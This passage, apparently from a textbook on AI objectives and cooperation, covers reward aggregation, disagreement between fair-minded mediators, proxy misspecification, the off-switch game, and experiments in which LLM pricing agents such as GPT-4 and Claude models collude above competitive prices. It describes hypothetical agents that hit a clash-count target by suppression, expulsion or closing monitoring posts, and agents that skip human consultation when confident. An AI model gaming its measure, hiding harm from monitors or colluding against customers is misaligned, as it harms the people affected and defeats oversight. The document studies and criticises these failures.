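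If one aim has strict priority over another, the smallest gain on the first outweighs any loss on the second. For example, a policy that scores 4.01 on the first aim and 0 on the second beats one that scores 4 and 10. The second aim matters only when policies tie on the first, and exact ties are rare when scores are estimates, so it may almost never affect the decision.

As Vamplew and colleagues note, a single number can't represent this kind of ordering, in which any increase in x outranks any change in y. The standard proof assumes that x and y can take any value in a range that, for y, includes 0 and 1. Suppose a formula f represented the ordering. For each value of x, f would rise as y went from 0 to 1, covering an interval from f(x, 0) to f(x, 1). Intervals for different values of x couldn't overlap, because a higher x always ranks higher. Each interval contains a fraction, so there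 would have to be at least as many fractions as values of x. But x can take any real value in its range, and there are more of those than there are fractions, so no such f exists.

A weighted sum can reproduce a strict priority for x over y if scores are whole numbers and the weight on x is large enough. If y runs from 0 to 10, the formula 11x + y ranks outcomes exactly as the priority does, since one more unit of x adds 11 and y can differ by at most 10. The formula fails when the priority applies to expected scores. A 5% chance of one more unit of x adds only 0.55 to the formula's expected value, so the agent would refuse it if it meant losing one unit of y, although the strict priority would require accepting it.

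A constraint has the opposite problem from a priority, because x takes full precedence until it meets the limit and then stops mattering. The agent therefore has no reason to leave a safety margin, so a small error in measuring x can make it violate the constraint. If no policy satisfies the constraint, the problem has no solution.

Constraints on averages are also easy to satisfy in unwelcome ways. If x only has to average 3 and the agent can randomise, it can station troops 30% of the time and allow free pumping the other 70%. The average outcome is then (3, 7), which satisfies the constraint and gives better livelihoods than the compromise, but fighting is constant during the 70% of the time when pumping is free.

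Learning programs often enforce a constraint through an adjustable penalty, which can bring back the problem with weighted sums. With a penalty weight λ (lambda), the program maximises y + λ(x − 3). Troops score 7λ, free pumping scores 10 − 3λ, and the compromise scores 4 + λ. The compromise beats troops only if λ is below 2/3 and beats free pumping only if λ is above 1.5. No λ meets both conditions, so the program never chooses the compromise, even though it is the best fixed policy that satisfies the constraint.

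Target ranges are also called homeostatic objectives, after the way the body keeps quantities such as temperature and salt within limits. Squaring the distances makes one large miss worse than several small ones. Two misses of 3 cost 18, while a single miss of 6 costs 36. The weakness is that someone has to know the right range, and an agent with an outdated one will resist improvements. If the districts' populations doubled, livelihoods might need to reach 9, and this agent would try to bring them back down to 7. (Whether a language model told to keep within a range actually does so is a separate question.)

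### Changing the weights after training

Whatever formula designers choose, they may later find that the weights were wrong. In *Exploring the Impact of Tunable Agents in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, O'Callaghan and Mannion (2021) trained agents whose weights an operator could change after training, and tested them in a simplified version of Wolfpack, the game in which wolves hunt prey on a grid. They used a method that Källström and Heintz introduced in 2019.

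Each wolf received four separate rewards:

- −1 for each step
- −1 for hitting a wall or obstacle
- 1 for catching the prey with no other wolf nearby
- 1 for being within three squares of the prey, together with another wolf, when one of them caught it

The weights on steps and walls stayed at 0.005 and 0.025. The wolves trained on five different splits of the remaining 0.97 between lone and team captures. A wolf's neural network received the current weights along with an image of the grid, so one network learned behaviour for every split.

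After 80,000 training games, changing the weights changed the wolves' behaviour without retraining. Wolves with a high weight on team captures typically moved towards each other first, then approached the prey together, often by different routes around an obstacle. Wolves with a high weight on lone captures went straight for the prey. The rate of team captures rose with the weight on them. This held even for weightings the wolves had not trained on and when the researchers added a third wolf.

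Agents trained for one fixed set of weights caught slightly more prey than tunable agents with the same weights. But when two copies of the same fixed cooperative network landed on the same square, the image showed only one wolf. They then made identical moves for the rest of the game, and neither approached the prey, because each appeared to have no partner.

The experiment provides less evidence about social dilemmas than its title suggests. In the researchers' measurements, cooperating gave a wolf a higher payoff whatever the other wolf did, so the wolves faced no dilemma. Those measurements also counted team captures for cooperative wolves and lone captures for competitive ones, which makes the payoffs hard to compare. The prey moved at random, so it was easier to catch alone than prey that tries to escape. Because the agents used weighted sums, the method would also miss any policy that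 lies where the Pareto front curves inward, whatever the weights.

### A public goods game with two rewards

In a public goods game, each player can put money in a common pot or keep it. The pot grows by some multiplier, and all players share it equally, including those who put in nothing. Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024), in *Learning in Multi-Objective Public Goods Games with Non-Linear Utilities*, treated the money from the pot and the money a player keeps as two separate rewards and combined them with the formula

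score = (money from the pot)^β + money kept

Suppose two players have 4 coins each and the multiplier is 1.5. If both contribute, each gets 6 coins from the pot. If only one contributes, each gets 3 from the pot, and the player who didn't contribute also keeps its own 4. With a multiplier of 2.5, each gets 10 from the pot if both contribute and 5 if only one does. The table shows a player's score when the other player contributes.

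| Exponent β | Multiplier 1.5: contribute / keep | Multiplier 2.5: contribute / keep |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4 / 5.7 | 3.2 / 6.2 |
| 1 | 6 / 7 | 10 / 9 |
| 2 | 36 / 13 | 100 / 29 |

The better choice in each cell is also better if the other player keeps its coins. At β = 1, the score is the number of coins, so a player contributes only at the higher multiplier. At β = 0.5 a player always keeps its coins, and at β = 2 it always contributes.

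Orzan and colleagues then trained 20 learning agents. In each training round, four of them played ten games in a row with a multiplier between 0.5 and 6.5. Agents with β = 0.5 cooperated far less at every multiplier, even above 4, where players get back more than one coin for each coin they put in the pot. Agents with β of 2 or more cooperated much more than those with β = 1. When the agents' exponents varied moderately around an average of 1, cooperation also declined in the games where it had been the norm.

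The researchers call agents with β below 1 risk-averse, because economists use such exponents to describe people who prefer a certain sum to a gamble with the same average. A simpler explanation for much of the result is that a low exponent shrinks the reward from the pot relative to the coins a player keeps. Putting coins in the pot is risky when a player doesn't know the multiplier or what others will do, but in the table both are known, and the exponent still reverses the choice. Agents with β = 0.5 also defected when they could observe the multiplier exactly.

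The exponent's effect also depends on the unit of money. If we count in hundreds of coins, the 6 coins from the pot become 0.06, which squares to 0.0036. A player with β = 2 would then score 0.0409 by keeping its coins, so it would keep them, even though the game hasn't changed. The finding that risk-averse agents cooperate less therefore applies to this formula and these amounts, and may not hold for risk-averse agents in general.

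More cooperation can leave both players worse off. At a multiplier of 0.5, two players who both contribute end up with 2 coins each instead of 4. Agents with high exponents still contributed some of the time at that multiplier, and did so more often as the exponent rose.

### Is a single number enough?

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) argues that intelligence and its many abilities can be understood as serving to maximise a single reward. Its best evidence is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go. Earlier researchers had worked separately on openings, tactics, endgames and other skills, each with its own objective, and had great difficulty combining them. AlphaZero received only +1 for a win and −1 for a loss at the end of each game, yet it learned all these skills together, including how to balance attack against defence. An agent can therefore learn to trade off many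 intermediate aims without a separate reward for each.

Silver and colleagues accept that agents may have several ultimate objectives, but say that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of them. They prefer a general method of maximising one reward because it would also solve the special cases. Vamplew and colleagues reply that methods for vector rewards are more general, because a single reward is a vector with one entry.

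They also object that weighted combinations miss some policies, as in the river example. That is a good argument against weighted sums, but a single reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum. A designer who wants the compromise could let the agent keep running totals for fighting and livelihoods, then give it the smaller total as its reward at the end. Under this single reward, (4, 4) scores higher than both extremes. The same approach works for any known formula that scores each completed run.

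A single reward can't represent an agent that scores its average outcome. If that agent scores by the minimum, it gives a coin flip between the two extremes 5 and each extreme 0. With a single reward, the expected reward from the flip always lies between the rewards for its two results, so the flip can't be better than both. Strict priorities are another exception. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) sets out the conditions that a goal must satisfy for a single reward to express it, without confirming or rejecting the reward hypothesis.

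Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology. Evolution selects for reproduction, but animals have separate drives such as hunger and thirst, and the value of food relative to water changes with an animal's condition. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a single reward can also vary with the agent's condition, such as by being larger for food when the agent is hungry.

Their practical arguments are stronger. People disagree about what matters and change their minds, and designers are unlikely to get the trade-offs right the first time. An agent that has learned a separate value for each aim can adapt quickly to new weights, as the tunable wolves did, while an agent that has seen only the combined reward has to learn again. Separate values can also help people understand why a decision went wrong, because the agent can report what it gave up on each aim and what other weights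 would have led to. When there is time, it can also refer unfamiliar trade-offs to a person, such as those caused by a parrot loose in an automated factory.

Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects and so learns to use tools, persuade people and perhaps build a pebble-collecting corporation. They take this to show how much intelligence a simple reward could produce. Vamplew and colleagues respond that the same agent might sacrifice everything else for pebbles, and they recommend including safety and ethics as separate objectives. This helps only if the designer thinks of the right objectives and combines them well. If pebbles and safety are added in a weighted sum with no cap on the pebble term, enough pebbles can still outweigh any harm.

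### When fair-minded agents disagree

Suppose two districts each send an AI mediator to negotiate over a new canal, and both mediators count the harvests of both districts. One maximises the sum of the harvests and proposes a canal that yields harvests of 9 and 3. The other maximises the smaller harvest and proposes a canal that yields 5 for each district. If they can't agree, nobody builds a canal and both districts get 0.

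Both mediators would rather have either canal than none. But suppose they must choose at the same time, and each thinks the other is equally likely to insist or give way. The mediator that maximises the sum expects 6 from insisting (half of 12) and 5 from giving way (half of 10). The mediator that maximises the smaller harvest expects 2.5 from insisting (half of 5) and 1.5 from giving way (half of 3). So both insist, and the districts get nothing.

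The mediators disagree about the welfare function, the formula that turns the two harvests into one score. Giving both more concern for the other district wouldn't help, since each already counts it fully. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) compares four such formulas from bargaining theory. All four are impartial, meaning that swapping the parties' positions doesn't change how good an outcome is. The table applies them to the canal, assuming that the mediators can also hold a lottery between the two plans and that they score its average outcome. A gain is what a district gets beyond the 0 it would have without an agreement.

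| Welfare function | Rule | Chance of (9, 3) in the lottery | Average harvests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | maximise the sum | 100% | 9, 3 |
| Nash | maximise the product of the gains | 62.5% | 7.5, 3.75 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | make gains proportional to the most each could gain | 53% | 7.1, 3.9 |
| Egalitarian | maximise the smaller gain | 0% | 5, 5 |

The utilitarian and egalitarian formulas require a common scale for the parties' outcomes. If we measured the second district's harvest in units a tenth as large, the plans would become (9, 30) and (5, 50). The equal plan would then have the higher sum, 55 to 39, and the unequal plan would have the higher minimum, 9 to 5, so each mediator would switch plans. Changing the units doesn't affect which lottery the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky formula selects. Under the Nash formula, however, one party can end up worse off when the available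 outcomes improve.

Welfare functions can still rule out some demands. Stastny and colleagues give the example of a choice between (15, 10) and (1, 11). The second party would prefer (1, 11), but it has a lower total, a lower minimum and more inequality, and no impartial welfare function ranks it higher. In symmetric disputes, such as a choice between (3, 2) and (2, 3), a fair coin flip is acceptable under every impartial welfare function. Reasonable agents therefore fail to agree mainly when the available agreements are asymmetric.

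### Learned agents with different principles

Stastny and colleagues tested this with learning agents that had trained separately, as agents from two companies might. In one game, two players repeatedly chose between two agreements, worth (4, 1) and (2, 2), and both got 0 whenever they chose differently. In another, they collected coins on a grid. They could collect shared coins only by moving onto them together, and these coins benefited one player more than the other. Each of the remaining coins belonged to one player, who could collect it alone. Always collecting the shared coins gave the largest total payoff, but a more equal division required letting the disadvantaged player sometimes take its own coin.

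The researchers used two training methods, LOLA and amTFT. With LOLA, each agent accounts for how its own behaviour affects what the other learns next. amTFT adapts tit-for-tat to more complicated games. An agent trained with it learns one policy that maximises a chosen welfare function and another that punishes its partner, and it switches to punishment when the partner appears to defect.

Separately trained agents usually cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and an ordinary coin game, where there is one obvious way to cooperate. In the two lopsided games, they did somewhat worse than agents trained together, even with the same welfare function, and much worse with different ones. Some amTFT agents in the coin game also misclassified a partner's different standard of fairness as defection and punished it.

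Stastny and colleagues propose giving an agent a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of one. If its partner seems to be following a different function from the set, the agent picks again at random from the set. It punishes only behaviour that none of its functions would explain. If the set contains two functions and the partner sticks to one of them, a random pick matches it half the time, so the agent needs two picks on average.

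The table shows results from the lopsided coin game. A score of 1 is the best possible under at least one of the two welfare functions, and 0 means cooperation failed completely. "Equality" here is the sum of the players' returns minus a penalty for inequality.

| First player's welfare functions | Second player's welfare functions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Sum | 0.82 |
| Sum | Equality | 0.12 |
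| Sum | Either | 0.69 |
| Either | Equality | 0.91 |
| Either | Either | 0.91 |

One flexible player was enough to prevent most of the damage. The clash also seems to depend on which player holds which principle. When the first player followed equality and the second followed the sum, the score appears to have been 0.92, possibly because each was then following the principle that favoured the other, so neither had much to object to.

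The drawback is that others can exploit a flexible agent. If one mediator accepts either canal and the other accepts only (9, 3), they will build the (9, 3) canal. A mediator that knows its counterpart is flexible can therefore get its preferred plan by refusing to consider any other. But if both mediators do this, they get 0 again.

Stastny and colleagues show that some of this problem would remain even with better algorithms. Suppose both canal plans are equilibria, and the first district's mediator follows the (9, 3) plan while the second's follows the (5, 5) plan. The first district can't get more than 5 from this mismatch, because otherwise its mediator would have had a reason to break the (5, 5) agreement by switching to the (9, 3) plan. For the same reason, the second district can't get more than 3. A mismatch therefore yields at most (5, 3), a lower total than either agreement. An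 agent that guarantees more than this to partners with other principles gives them a reason to hold out for those principles.

The experiments also make agreement easier than it would be in practice, because the agents knew each other's rewards and the researchers wrote the list of acceptable welfare functions by hand. A real district might exaggerate how badly it needs water, and a flexible mediator would then have to work out whether its counterpart had a different idea of fairness or was lying about its needs.

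## How can an agent meet its objective and defeat its purpose?

The mediators in the canal dispute at least counted both districts' harvests, but many written objectives leave out most of what people value. Suppose a designer wants the two river districts to live well together and tells an agent to reduce armed clashes to zero. The agent could do this in several ways that would horrify the designer.

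| Method | What the agent does | Why the count falls to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | kills or drives out the people of one district | nobody is left to fight |
| Suppression | stations troops everywhere and jails protesters | nobody dares to fight |
| Surrender | makes the weaker district give up its water | the weaker district has stopped resisting |
| Separation | closes the border and keeps everyone away from the river | the two sides never meet |
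| Under-recording | closes the monitoring posts | nobody reports the fighting |

All five methods score better than a negotiated peace in which farmers still fight once or twice a year. Under-recording clashes works only if the agent's reward depends on reports, and independent observers can make it harder. The other four methods actually stop the fighting, so more accurate records won't reveal a problem.

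Some of these methods are sometimes acceptable. A buffer zone can save lives, and a district may reasonably drop a weak claim, so a designer who banned all five would rule out some good settlements. But the clash count doesn't measure how much a method harms the people involved. The danger also grows with the agent's abilities. A mediator without troops can't suppress anyone, though it may be able to push the weaker district into giving up.

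### Would minimising suffering justify extinction?

The philosopher Karl Popper suggested in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that public policy should aim to reduce avoidable suffering and leave the pursuit of happiness to individuals. In a short objection published in the journal *Mind* in 1958, R. N. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could kill all of humanity instantly and painlessly. If people live on, some will suffer before they die, so a ruler whose only duty is to minimise suffering must use the weapon.

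The arithmetic is the same as for the clash count. Suppose a life contains 90 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. An agent that counts both happiness and suffering values the life at 80 and wants it to continue. An agent that counts only suffering prefers a painless death, because that means 0 units of suffering instead of 10.

One reply is that Popper never proposed this as the only moral rule. He listed it beside tolerance and resistance to tyranny, and a ruler who kills everyone violates both. This defends Popper but concedes that the aim is dangerous by itself. In *The World Destruction Argument*, Simon Knutsson develops a second reply, that ordinary utilitarianism faces a similar objection. To maximise total happiness, an agent should kill everyone if it could replace them with happier beings. Counting happiness as well as suffering therefore doesn't remove the problem. Many people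 who give priority to suffering also accept a separate duty not to kill, which a designer would write as a constraint.

### What happens to the things an objective leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when an incomplete objective is harmful. In their model, the world has several attributes, and people always prefer more of each. The attributes draw on the same limited resources. The agent's objective is a proxy that rises with some attributes and leaves out the rest.

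Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The site's true value is the sum of these four quantities, and because users' attention is limited, the squares of the quantities can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure but well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers tell the agent to maximise only revenue plus quality.

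Suppose the site starts with little revenue or quality, and no attribute can fall below zero.

| Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the agent improves the site, because revenue and quality were low. The total peaks when all four attributes are equal and then falls, while the proxy keeps rising. The last step adds only 0.14 to the proxy but uses up all the remaining diversity and well-being. Designers who checked halfway through would see good results and might see no reason to intervene.

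Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation settles at some final state, every attribute omitted from the objective ends at its minimum. They argue that the agent doesn't stop earlier because it can always convert a little more diversity or well-being into revenue or quality.

Reaching the minimum need not be a disaster. In the table, the site ends less than 2 points below where it started. A second theorem gives the conditions under which optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the true value below any level we care to name. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. (Formally, for every level of value, the set of possible states at least that good must be closed and bounded.)

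The first condition holds, for example, if the attributes' values add together, as do their resource costs, every extra unit has at least some minimum cost, and each attribute's benefit per unit of resource shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. It fails if one attribute can always replace another at a constant rate. If people cared only about the sum of revenue and well-being, and one unit of either always cost one unit of the other, turning all the well-being into revenue would leave them no worse off.

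The theorem also assumes that the agent can always raise the proxy by increasing the proxy's attributes. This doesn't hold for a clash count, which can't go below zero. Still, as with a target range, the agent can nearly always make a clash slightly less likely, and the money it spends on troops to do so could have repaired canals.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell derive two remedies. In the first, the agent leaves every attribute omitted from its proxy exactly as it was, so any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. But in the example, diversity and well-being take up 98 of the 100 available units. An agent that must keep both at 7 can't improve anything, and the total stays at 16.

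The second remedy is for people to revise the proxy regularly, each time including the attributes that would add the most value per unit of resource. At the start these are revenue and quality. Once all four attributes reach 5, people should stop the agent. This works if the agent wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and lets them change its objective. If the agent can be wasteful, it might destroy a great deal of well-being for a trivial gain in revenue before the first revision, and people can rule out a loss only by switching it off immediately.

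Combining the two remedies works best in theory. In each round, the proxy contains only two attributes, the one that would add the most value per unit of resource and the one that would add the least, and everything else stays fixed. The agent might first trade diversity for revenue until both are 5, then well-being for quality, which brings the total to 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure reaches the best possible state if the gains from each attribute diminish suitably. But the second round requires the agent to measure well-being, which the designers left out because it was hard to measure.

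### Is a ceasefire a good proxy for peace?

The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung used the term "negative peace" for the absence of war and direct violence. In a 1969 article, he defined "positive peace" as the absence of structural violence, meaning avoidable harm that comes from how a society is organised. He wrote that a death from tuberculosis in the eighteenth century was probably unavoidable, but that such a death is a form of violence when the world has the medicine to prevent it. If the downstream district goes hungry under a river treaty that nobody breaks, the districts have only negative peace.

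A signed agreement may not even indicate negative peace. Pospieszna and Schneider (2011), in *Power Sharing Provisions and Long-Term Success of Mediation in Internal Conflicts*, note that mediated agreements between Angola's warring parties in 1989, 1991 and 1994 all failed. Mediated agreements in Liberia and the Comoros in 2003 and in Indonesia in 2005 brought more durable peace.

Signing an agreement and keeping the peace also seem to have different causes. In Pospieszna and Schneider's statistical analysis of civil wars, the mediator's type and strategy, which affect whether the parties sign, did not affect whether peace lasted. Agreements that shared political power did last longer. An agent that learned only from whether parties signed would therefore learn the wrong lessons about how to make peace last.

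Beardsley (2008), in *Agreement without Peace*, examined international crises from 1918 to 2001 and found that mediation helps in the short run but can leave a less durable agreement. A mediator can offer aid or threaten sanctions to make a deal attractive. As the mediator's influence fades and their own demands change, the parties may no longer want the deal they signed.

Ruhe and Volg (2021) re-examined this evidence in *Sticks and carrots for peace* and reached a different conclusion. They found that crises with manipulative mediation, in which the mediator uses such threats and rewards, had considerably more stable outcomes than crises without mediation. The advantage weakened over time and was no longer statistically significant after several years. Lighter mediation made no clear difference.

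Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Suppose a mediated peace has a 2% risk of collapse in each of its first five years and an 8% risk in each later year, while an unmediated peace has a 6% risk every year.

| Years since the agreement | Mediated peace still holding | Unmediated peace still holding |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 73% |
| 10 | 60% | 54% |
| 15 | 39% | 40% |

From the sixth year, the mediated peace is the more fragile of the two, but it is still more likely to have lasted at every point until about the fifteenth year. In his reply, *Clarifying the mediation dilemma*, Beardsley accepts that the proportion of settlements still holding gives a clearer picture of the policy trade-off, and that lighter mediation helps less than he had thought. But he maintains that testing his theory requires looking at changes in the yearly risk, and that almost all of his original conclusions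 still stand.

Other work suggests that the mediator's methods matter. Beardsley, Biswas and colleagues (2006), in *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes*, found that manipulation was the most effective way to secure formal agreements, while helping the parties communicate was the most effective way to reduce tension afterwards. *Mediating International Crises*, which combined historical data with experiments on people, found that mediated crises tended to be less tense in the long run.

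All these comparisons face a selection problem, because mediators often take the hardest cases. For example, peace might last in 30% of hard disputes and 80% of easy ones without a mediator, and a mediator might add 10 percentage points to each. If hard disputes make up 80% of mediated cases and 20% of unmediated ones, peace lasts in 50% of mediated disputes and 70% of unmediated ones. Mediation then appears to do harm, even though it helps in both kinds of dispute. Researchers can adjust only for differences they have measured, such as how long a war lasted.

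The same problem affects comparisons of how wars end. In *Ending Civil Wars* (2010), Monica Duffy Toft found that civil wars from 1940 to 2002 were more likely to restart after a negotiated settlement than after a victory, and that rebel victories were especially stable. But settlements may be more common where neither side can win, and in those wars both sides often keep the means to fight again. The length of the peace also leaves out the people who die while one side fights on to victory. An agent that maximised it might therefore help the stronger side win, which is close to suppression in the first table.

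What happens after the parties sign a deal may matter more. Walter (2002) found in *Committing to Peace* that about a third of negotiations to end civil wars between 1940 and 1992 led to a settlement that the parties carried out. Negotiations almost always succeeded if a third party helped to enforce or verify the transition, and almost always failed otherwise. This fits the earlier point that rivals often can't commit themselves to a deal.

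To address the selection problem, Virginia Page Fortna (2004) first studied what determines where peacekeepers go after civil wars, then allowed for those factors when she compared how long peace lasted with and without peacekeepers. She concluded that international intervention helps to maintain peace. The wider evidence is mixed, however. Pospieszna and Schneider found that outside guarantees did not ensure lasting peace, and they cite other studies in which peacekeeping had no significant effect.

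If Walter and Fortna are right, much of the work of securing peace comes after the parties sign an agreement. An agent whose task ends when they sign has no reason to do that work.

### A stable peace at the customers' expense

Even lasting cooperation can harm people outside it. Firms that sell similar products face something like a prisoner's dilemma, in which they cooperate by keeping prices high and defect by undercutting each other. Patience, retaliation and concern for the other players helped agents cooperate in earlier examples, and here they help firms overcharge customers. If every firm valued its rivals' profits as much as its own (w = 1), the firms would charge the monopoly price, the price a single owner of all of them would choose.

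In 2020, the economists Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action by trial and error. They could not communicate, but they learned to charge more than the competitive price, at which no firm can gain in a single round by changing only its own price. When a rival cut its price, they charged low prices for several rounds and then gradually returned to high ones. Later researchers questioned whether all such results reflect coordination, since programs that explore too little can also get stuck at high prices. The programs also needed long and costly training.

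Language models don't need that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told two copies of GPT-4 to maximise long-run profit in the same kind of market. Each saw past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. The prompt didn't suggest cooperating with the rival.

The researchers compared two prompts with the same main goal. The first repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, while the second encouraged riskier experiments and included a reminder that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level in 21 runs of 300 rounds each, but the first led to substantially higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price. When asked, GPT-4 could already answer that undercutting sells more.

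The researchers also tried a version of the second prompt that told the agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones. In February 2026, they repeated the first prompt with GPT-5.2. The figures are averages over the last 50 rounds.

| Market | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive level | 1.47 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4, prompt mentions undercutting | 1.69 | 28.6 |
| GPT-4, same prompt, earlier profits preferred | 1.69 | 28.3 |
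| GPT-5.2, prompt repeats the profit goal | 1.79 | 27.2 |
| Monopoly level | 1.92 | 33.8 |

Instructing the agents to prefer earlier profits made almost no difference, although an impatient agent should care less about retaliation and cut its price more readily. The instruction also made the agents more likely to mention price wars in their notes. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future, even to say it matters less, led the model to consider it more.

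To test whether notes about avoiding a price war affect prices, the researchers returned to an earlier round, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence of this kind, and ran the round again. Prices rose by about 5% of the markup a monopoly would charge. Sentences recommending undercutting lowered prices by a similar amount. Notes about avoiding a price war are therefore probably one cause of the high prices, though the replacement also erased the agent's other notes.

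By the standard formula for this type of demand, moving from the competitive price to the monopoly price costs customers about 39 in the table's units of profit, more than the roughly 23 it earns the two firms combined. A welfare function that counted only the firms would rank this as an improvement.

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), two agents bid for shares of a resource. When each bid 0.5, each had a net gain of 0.5. When both lowered their bids to 0.1, each gained 0.9 and still received half the resource. The paper treats the low-bid outcome as the social optimum because it counts only the bidders' gains. But the resource's owner receives 0.2 instead of 1, so the bidders' combined extra gain of 0.8 comes entirely from the owner. The experiment is weak evidence of spontaneous collusion, since the prompt recommended low bids and punishment.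 Agents told to maximise their gain in a single round competed as theory predicts.

Collusion is harder with more firms, and real competitors may use different models. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) put four firms in a similar market and ran each combination of models 20 times for 200 rounds. If all four charge the monopoly price of 2.05, each earns 0.20 a round. If one cuts its price to 1.50, it earns 0.34 and each rival earns 0.08. If the rivals then switched to competitive prices forever, every firm would earn 0.08 a round, so the cut would pay only for a firm with a discount factor below about 0.54.

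Lee measured collusion by the share of the extra profit from monopoly pricing that the firms captured. With the same prompt, four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79%, four of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 72% and four of DeepSeek's Flash model 24%. Four copies of GPT-5 nano captured none because their prices drifted above the monopoly level, where they lost so many sales that the extra profit disappeared. A regulator who looked only at profits would see no collusion in this market, although its customers faced the highest prices. Lee therefore reports a separate measure of prices.

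Mixing models did not reliably protect customers. Compared with what the single-model markets would lead us to expect, markets with Gemini firms were more collusive and markets with Claude firms were less collusive. Gemini tended to start with the highest price and hold it, while its partners charged a few cents less and took more of the profit. The agents were the cheapest models from each company, with reasoning at its lowest setting, so stronger models may behave differently.

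Collusion can also involve firms that don't compete with each other. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso in which online platforms and sellers independently learn complementary ways to exploit the biases of AI shopping assistants.

### What designers can do about it

The most direct response is to measure more of what matters. The river agent's score could include harvests, arrests and how freely people cross the border. On the recommendation site, adding diversity to the proxy raises the final total from 14.1 to 17.3, which is better than the starting point, but well-being still falls to zero. Broader measures reduce the damage, but the agent still has an incentive to sacrifice whatever they leave out, and each new measure gives it another number to manipulate.

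Constraints can protect an attribute the objective omits without the designer having to put an exact value on it. If diversity and well-being are not allowed to fall below 4, the agent raises revenue and quality to 5.8 each and the total is 19.7, close to the maximum of 20. However, the designer has to know what to protect and be able to measure it. For example, a rule against killing doesn't stop the river agent from expelling people or cutting off their water.

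Someone also has to enforce the constraint. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which pairs of language models acted as competing firms. Telling the models in the prompt not to collude did not reduce collusion, but an external enforcement mechanism did. However, enforcement can act only on behaviour that somebody detects.

Another option is to limit how hard the agent optimises, which *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists among the proposed responses to flawed objectives. On the site, the agent should stop when the proxy reaches 10, but knowing that figure requires knowing how to value the attributes the proxy leaves out.

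Penalties for side effects avoid the need to list every attribute. Armstrong and Levinstein propose penalising an agent for making the world very different from how it would have been without the agent. But a general measure of change treats good and bad changes alike. Suppose an occupation and a treaty would both end the clashes, and the treaty would also reopen markets and roads. If the treaty changes daily life more, any penalty on change makes the agent prefer the occupation.

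Krakovna and colleagues instead penalise an agent for making states of the world unreachable. The penalty is large for killing people, since nobody can undo it. It is much smaller for suppression, even if people suffer under it for years, because a later government could end it.

Designers can also leave the agent uncertain about the objective, so that it has a reason to consult people. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed this idea in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Suppose the river agent is considering closing the border and sees a 60% chance that people would value the closure at 10 and a 40% chance that they would value it at −20. Closing the border at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and doing nothing is worth 0. Asking someone who knows the answer is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because that person will allow the closure only if it is good.

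The incentive to ask weakens as the agent becomes more confident or the person less reliable. If the agent is 90% sure that the closure is good, acting at once is worth 7. Asking a person who answers wrongly 30% of the time is worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.3 × 20 = 5.7. The agent therefore acts without asking, and its uncertainty gives no protection if its confidence is misplaced.

The person an agent asks may also represent only some of the people affected. A pricing agent that asks its owner whether to keep prices high may well get an honest yes, but customers will still be paying the high prices.

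## Do language models act on the objective they are given?

The pricing agents did harm by pursuing the objective they were given. A language model may also pursue a different one. Its designer usually sets the objective in a prompt, after training has already given the model dispositions such as a habit of cooperating, and a prompt may only partly override them. (How far it does so is also at issue in the dispute over simulated crises.)

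The model also has to interpret the prompt. "Get the best result for your district" could mean taking as much water as possible this year, taking more than the other district, or securing a lasting deal.

If an agent acts on an objective, its behaviour should change when we alter the payoffs enough to make another action better, and stay the same when we alter something the objective ignores. Language models have failed both tests.

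### Payoffs that should matter and payoffs that should not

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. The model decided what it would do in each role in six versions of the game with different payoffs. The paper compared the model's choices with those of 112 people from an earlier study.

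The table shows two of the versions and the average of all six. The four payoffs are the points for exploiting a cooperator, for mutual cooperation, for mutual defection and for being exploited.

| Payoffs | Cooperate as first player: people / GPT-4o | Return the other's cooperation: people / GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 90, 45, 15, 10 | 18% / 94% | 15% / 90% |
| 80, 75, 30, 20 | 43% / 98% | 50% / 98% |
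| All six versions | 30% / 97% | 31% / 98% |

A player who returns cooperation gives up 45 points in the first version and 5 in the second. People returned it more than three times as often in the second version, while GPT-4o nearly always returned it.

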